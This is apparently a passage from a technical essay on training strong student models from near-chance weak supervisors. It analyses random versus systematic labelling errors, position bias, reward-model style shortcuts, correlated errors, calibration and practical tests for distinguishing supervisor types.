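So if a near-chance supervisor has firm opinions on many questions, many of those opinions are wrong. Let m(x) be the amount by which the supervisor's more common answer to x exceeds one half, and let M be its average. A question adds m(x) to the average margin if the more common answer is right and subtracts m(x) if it is wrong. If each question counts in proportion to m(x), the share of more common answers that are right is

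1/2 + γ/(2M).

For the half-reliable supervisor, M is 0.29 and this share is 51.7%. It reaches 100% only when M is as small as γ.

The naysayer violates the assumption because it rejects 97% of true statements, but an adjusted student can still learn everything from it. Its answers hardly depend on the question, though. On a balanced task, a supervisor's rate of "yes" answers is always 2γ higher for true statements than for false ones. In this case the difference is two percentage points.

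### Random errors and the model's preferred answer

To give a one-word reply, a language model assigns a probability to each possible answer and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature increases or reduces the differences between the probabilities, but never changes which answer is most likely. At temperature zero, the model always gives that answer.

A language model that behaved like the random supervisor would therefore answer every question correctly at temperature zero. If a model is right on 90% of questions at temperature zero, and someone raises the temperature until it gives its preferred answer to each question only 51.25% of the time, its labels will be 51% accurate. A flexible student trained on enough of these labels would still recover the 90% accuracy. Random errors at this rate suggest a capable supervisor whose answers were scrambled,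 like a person who knows the answers but clicks carelessly.

A model that is near chance because it doesn't know the answers is also near chance at temperature zero. The noisy-optimal classifier is the same at every temperature, so a flexible student trained on the model's sampled answers does no better. The same is true when students train on the model's probabilities, as in the language tasks of Burns and colleagues. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the most common final answer over many attempts takes the place of the answer at temperature zero, because the reasoning varies between attempts.

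Smaller models vary more in their answers to the same question. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeated multiple-choice questions and found that small models answered 53% to 79% of them consistently, compared with 96% to 99% for medium-sized models. In Ali (2026), *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, models answered each of 500 multiple-choice questions 100 times. SmolLM2-1.7B gave a mix of right and wrong answers (5% to 95% right) on 406 questions, compared with 43 for Qwen2.5-7B.

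This rules out a strict rule follower, at least when the small models answer at these temperatures. It doesn't show that they answer at random, because a model that gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question in 20% of attempts also varies, and its majority answer is wrong. Even at the low end of the consistency range, where a supervisor always gives the same answer to 53% of questions, M would be at least 0.265. If that supervisor were 51% accurate, its preferred answers would be right at most 52% of the time, again counting each question in proportion to m(x).

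### A preference for one answer

Some small models resemble the naysayer. Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest of 24 models Ali compared, answered 35.0% of the 500 four-option questions correctly. It chose "A" 81% of the time, although "A" was correct for only about a quarter of the questions. When Ali rotated the options, the model was accurate if the correct answer was at "A" and did worse than guessing otherwise.

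Ali fitted a model in which Llama-3.2-1B either knows an answer or guesses, and estimated that 90% of its guesses are "A". If guesses are right a quarter of the time on average, an accuracy of 35% means it knows about 13% of the answers. It should then be right about 91% of the time when the correct answer is "A" and 16% of the time otherwise.

But moving the cut-off helps the naysayer's student only because each "yes" is random and slightly more likely for true statements. Llama-3.2-1B answered at temperature zero, so every question got one fixed answer, and an "A" on a question it didn't know carried no information about the truth. The yes-or-no equivalent is a supervisor that knows a fixed 2% of the answers and says "no" to everything else. Like the naysayer, it is 51% accurate and rarely says "yes", but no cut-off gets its student past 51%.

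The preference also depends on the prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct option at "A" for every question in a large multiple-choice test, then at "B", "C" and "D". The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points. "Examples" means the prompt included five solved questions, and "reasoning" means it included an instruction to think step by step.

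| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Examples made the smallest model's preference much stronger, and reasoning removed most of it. Li and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length were almost unaffected by position. The problem was often worse in other languages. GPT-5.2 showed a difference of 20.8 points in Chinese, even with reasoning.

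These are differences between positions, so they don't show that any of the models was near chance. A model's bias towards a particular letter is plausibly stronger when it has less information about the answer, but Ali could not establish whether the bias affects only guesses or also answers based on partial information.

This kind of bias is easy to remedy by tossing a fair coin for each label to decide whether to ask if the statement is true or if it is false. If the naysayer prefers the word "no", that preference then affects true and false statements equally. Both flip rates become (0.97 + 0.01)/2 = 0.49, and the naysayer becomes the random supervisor. The same method turns the supervisor that knows a fixed 2% of the answers into the guesser, which is no better for the student.

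### Shortcuts that reverse some of the labels

Reward models are the closest measured examples of near-chance supervisors on a two-way choice. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested them on pairs of a correct and an incorrect reply. Each reply came in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every style of the correct reply with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question. Three are "easy" because the correct reply is longer or more formatted, three are "normal" because the styles match, and three are "hard" because the incorrect reply is longer or more formatted.

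*Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones. A model that always chose the more elaborate reply would score 100% on easy pairs, 0% on hard pairs and 50% on normal ones, for an average of 50%.

The best reward model of 2024 on this benchmark, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, partly fits that description. It was right on 54.5% of the code comparisons overall but on only 30.7% of the hard ones, which implies about 66% on the rest. Two judges with almost the same accuracy can have opposite biases. Tulu-2-DPO-13B scored 51.8% on code and 51.4% on mathematics. Over all subjects, it scored 86.9% on easy pairs and 37.7% on hard ones. SOLAR-10.7B was also near chance on code, with 49.6%, but over all subjects it scored higher on hard pairs (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%), so it seems to favour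 shorter replies.

With only 228 coding questions, these overall scores are hard to distinguish from 50%. If each question counts as one observation, the standard error is 3.3 points, so Skywork's overall 54.5% is only 1.4 standard errors above chance. Its 30.7% on hard pairs is more than six standard errors below chance, so the harmful pattern is much better established than the small overall advantage.

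Reversing such a judge's verdicts on the hard pairs would require already knowing which replies are correct, because a pair counts as hard only when the incorrect reply is the more elaborate one. A student has only the judge's verdicts, which usually favour the more elaborate reply, so it learns to favour that reply too. These reward models also give the same pair the same scores every time, so their verdicts follow a fixed rule. In one comparison of four reward models from the same family, those with higher accuracy on hard chat pairs produced language models that relied less on style, as one would expect if students learn the judge's preference for elaborate replies.

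How close these models are to chance also depends on the benchmark. *RM-Bench* contains as many hard pairs as easy ones, and this balance can bring even a judge with strong preferences down to chance. If correct replies are usually more detailed in ordinary use, the same shortcut would give an accuracy well above 50% there.

### Errors that several models share

Accurate models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* made larger comparisons and found that two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, where random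 choices would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Shared mistakes are evidence against random errors, because errors that fall at the same rate on every question would rarely coincide this often. But none of these averages describes near-chance models, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models had more similar errors. Agreement among weak models is therefore probably lower, though all pairs among 349 models on one leaderboard agreed more often than random choices would.

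Some of that agreement may come from models favouring particular answer letters. Two models that answer "A" whenever they are unsure will share many wrong answers without sharing any misconception. Ali looked for groups of questions that the 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, after accounting for the models' overall skill and the questions' difficulty. The strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer. When Ali moved the answers to other letters, the pattern moved with the letter and hardly followed the question. It depended largely on Llama-3.2-1B, and only weaker patterns remained without it.

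Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so the useful figure is how often two supervisors are both wrong. Two supervisors that are each right 51% of the time would both be wrong on 24% of questions if their errors were independent, and on 49% if they followed the same rule. If the figure for near-chance supervisors is above 24%, asking several of them would not provide the independent errors that the three-label theorem needs.

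### What calibrated confidence can and can't show

A supervisor is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence. Burns and colleagues report that their weak models' labels were "typically well-calibrated". They also tried training students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the weak model was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, such as 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%.

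The improvement at 60% suggests that the weak models' errors were spread unevenly, since otherwise the confident labels would have been no more accurate than the rest. The weak models resembled the guesser in this way, which is certain of a few answers and unsure of the others. But we should not expect the same benefit at 51%.

If a calibrated supervisor is 51% accurate, its average confidence in its preferred answer is also 51%. Since that confidence is never below 50%, the argument that limited the flip rates also limits the average confidence over the top share s of labels to at most 1/2 + γ/s. The most confident 20% of labels can therefore be at most 55% accurate, and the most confident 5% at most 70%. At 60% accuracy, the most confident 20% could all be correct. Even under ideal conditions, confidence is much less useful for picking out correct labels when the supervisor is 51% accurate.

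Calibration also doesn't prevent the supervisor from misleading the student. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 60% confidence, and 600 are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it answers each question the same way every time, the flip rate is 1 on the 400 it gets wrong. A rule follower that reported 51% confidence in every answer would also be perfectly calibrated, and its student would still learn the rule.

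The half-reliable supervisor could also be calibrated overall if it reported 51% confidence every time. It would be 29 points underconfident on one half of the questions and 29 points overconfident on the other, and these errors would cancel in the average. A supervisor calibrated on each half separately couldn't have an accuracy of 22% on either, because confidence in a preferred answer is never below 50%. Someone who suspects that a supervisor is unreliable on certain questions should therefore check its calibration on those questions separately.

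The bounds on the student's errors in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* depend on both the weak model's accuracy and its calibration, and a near-chance supervisor can be well calibrated but not accurate.

### Telling the supervisors apart

The table shows what three tests would find for each of the five supervisors. It assumes that the half-reliable supervisor's two halves each contain as many true statements as false ones.

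| Supervisor | Agreement when asked twice | Share of "yes" labels | What clean examples reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.02% | 50% | The same accuracy on every kind of question |
| Naysayer | 96.1% | 2% | "Yes" labels are right 75% of the time, "no" labels about 50.5% |
| Guesser | 51% | about 50% | The questions it knows, if they have something in common |
| Rule follower | 100% | depends on the rule | Its errors, if they follow a simple pattern |
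| Half-reliable | 66.8% | 50% | Very different accuracy on the two halves |

Sampling a supervisor twice on each question can reveal that some of its majority answers are wrong. If it answers a two-class question correctly with probability p, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is at least one half, 1 − p is no larger than p, so this is at most p² + p(1 − p) = p. Averaged over all questions, the agreement rate is therefore at most the supervisor's accuracy if its flip rates never exceed one half. If a supervisor with 51% accuracy gives the same answer twice on 60% of questions, some of its majority answers must be wrong. The same limit holds with more than two classes if the correct answer is always the most common one.

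Distinguishing the random supervisor from the guesser efficiently takes more than two answers per question. If each answers 500 questions ten times, the guesser should give ten identical answers on about 11 questions, and the random supervisor on about one. Each answer needs its own random seed, the number that starts the model's random draws. When Ali used one seed for all the questions in a round, the answers in that round tended towards the same letters.

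Repeating the questions that received a rare "yes" helps distinguish the naysayer from a supervisor that knows a few fixed answers and says "no" to the rest. The naysayer repeats a "yes" only about 2.5% of the time, while the other supervisor always does. Overall consistency doesn't distinguish them, because both are consistent.

Checking the noisy base rate, the share of "yes" labels, is the easiest test and quickly reveals a preference for one answer. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about scientific literature that answered 84% of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly. The system chose the last option 22 times, when an even spread would have given 12.5. Asking again with the options in different orders changed four answers and raised accuracy to 92%. The sample is small, and the test depends on knowing roughly how common each correct answer is. It also misses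 any bias that pushes labels towards each answer equally often, such as a rule based on length.

A third test also needs no clean labels beyond those used to measure the supervisor's accuracy. If no flip rate exceeds one half, the true labelling is the best possible predictor of the supervisor's labels, and it agrees with only 51% of them. So if a classifier trained on some of the labels predicts more than 51% of the supervisor's labels on new questions, the supervisor makes consistent errors that a student can learn. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models often agreed with their weak supervisors at a rate higher than the supervisors' accuracy. This happened on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward-model data, though those supervisors were not generally near chance.

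Clean labels can then show where the errors are. If the half-reliable supervisor's two halves are known, about nine clean labels from the unreliable half are enough to put its accuracy there two standard errors below 50%. Confirming that its overall accuracy is above 50% takes about 10,000 clean labels. A large difference between two groups of questions is therefore much easier to detect than a small overall advantage over chance, but only if one knows which groups to compare. Someone who tests 20 irrelevant features at the 5% significance level should expect one to look important by luck.

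Predicting errors is also harder for some supervisors than for others. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning when to trust a weak teacher and describes identifying the correct weak labels as the key challenge. On a yes-or-no task, anyone who knows whether a label is right also knows the answer. For the supervisor who overlooks "not", one feature predicts every error. But if a rule follower says "yes" to every long statement, and long statements are true about half the time, predicting all its errors would require knowing which long statements are true.

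More unlabelled data can't replace the clean labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two situations with numerical answers in which the inputs, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are all identical. Training a student on the first supervisor's answers, rather than using those answers directly, raises the average squared error by 1 in one situation and lowers it by 3 in the other. The student can't represent part of the supervisor's answers, and whether losing that part helps depends on the true answers. Without clean labels, any method for deciding whether to train the student has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in one of the two situations, however many unlabelled inputs it has.
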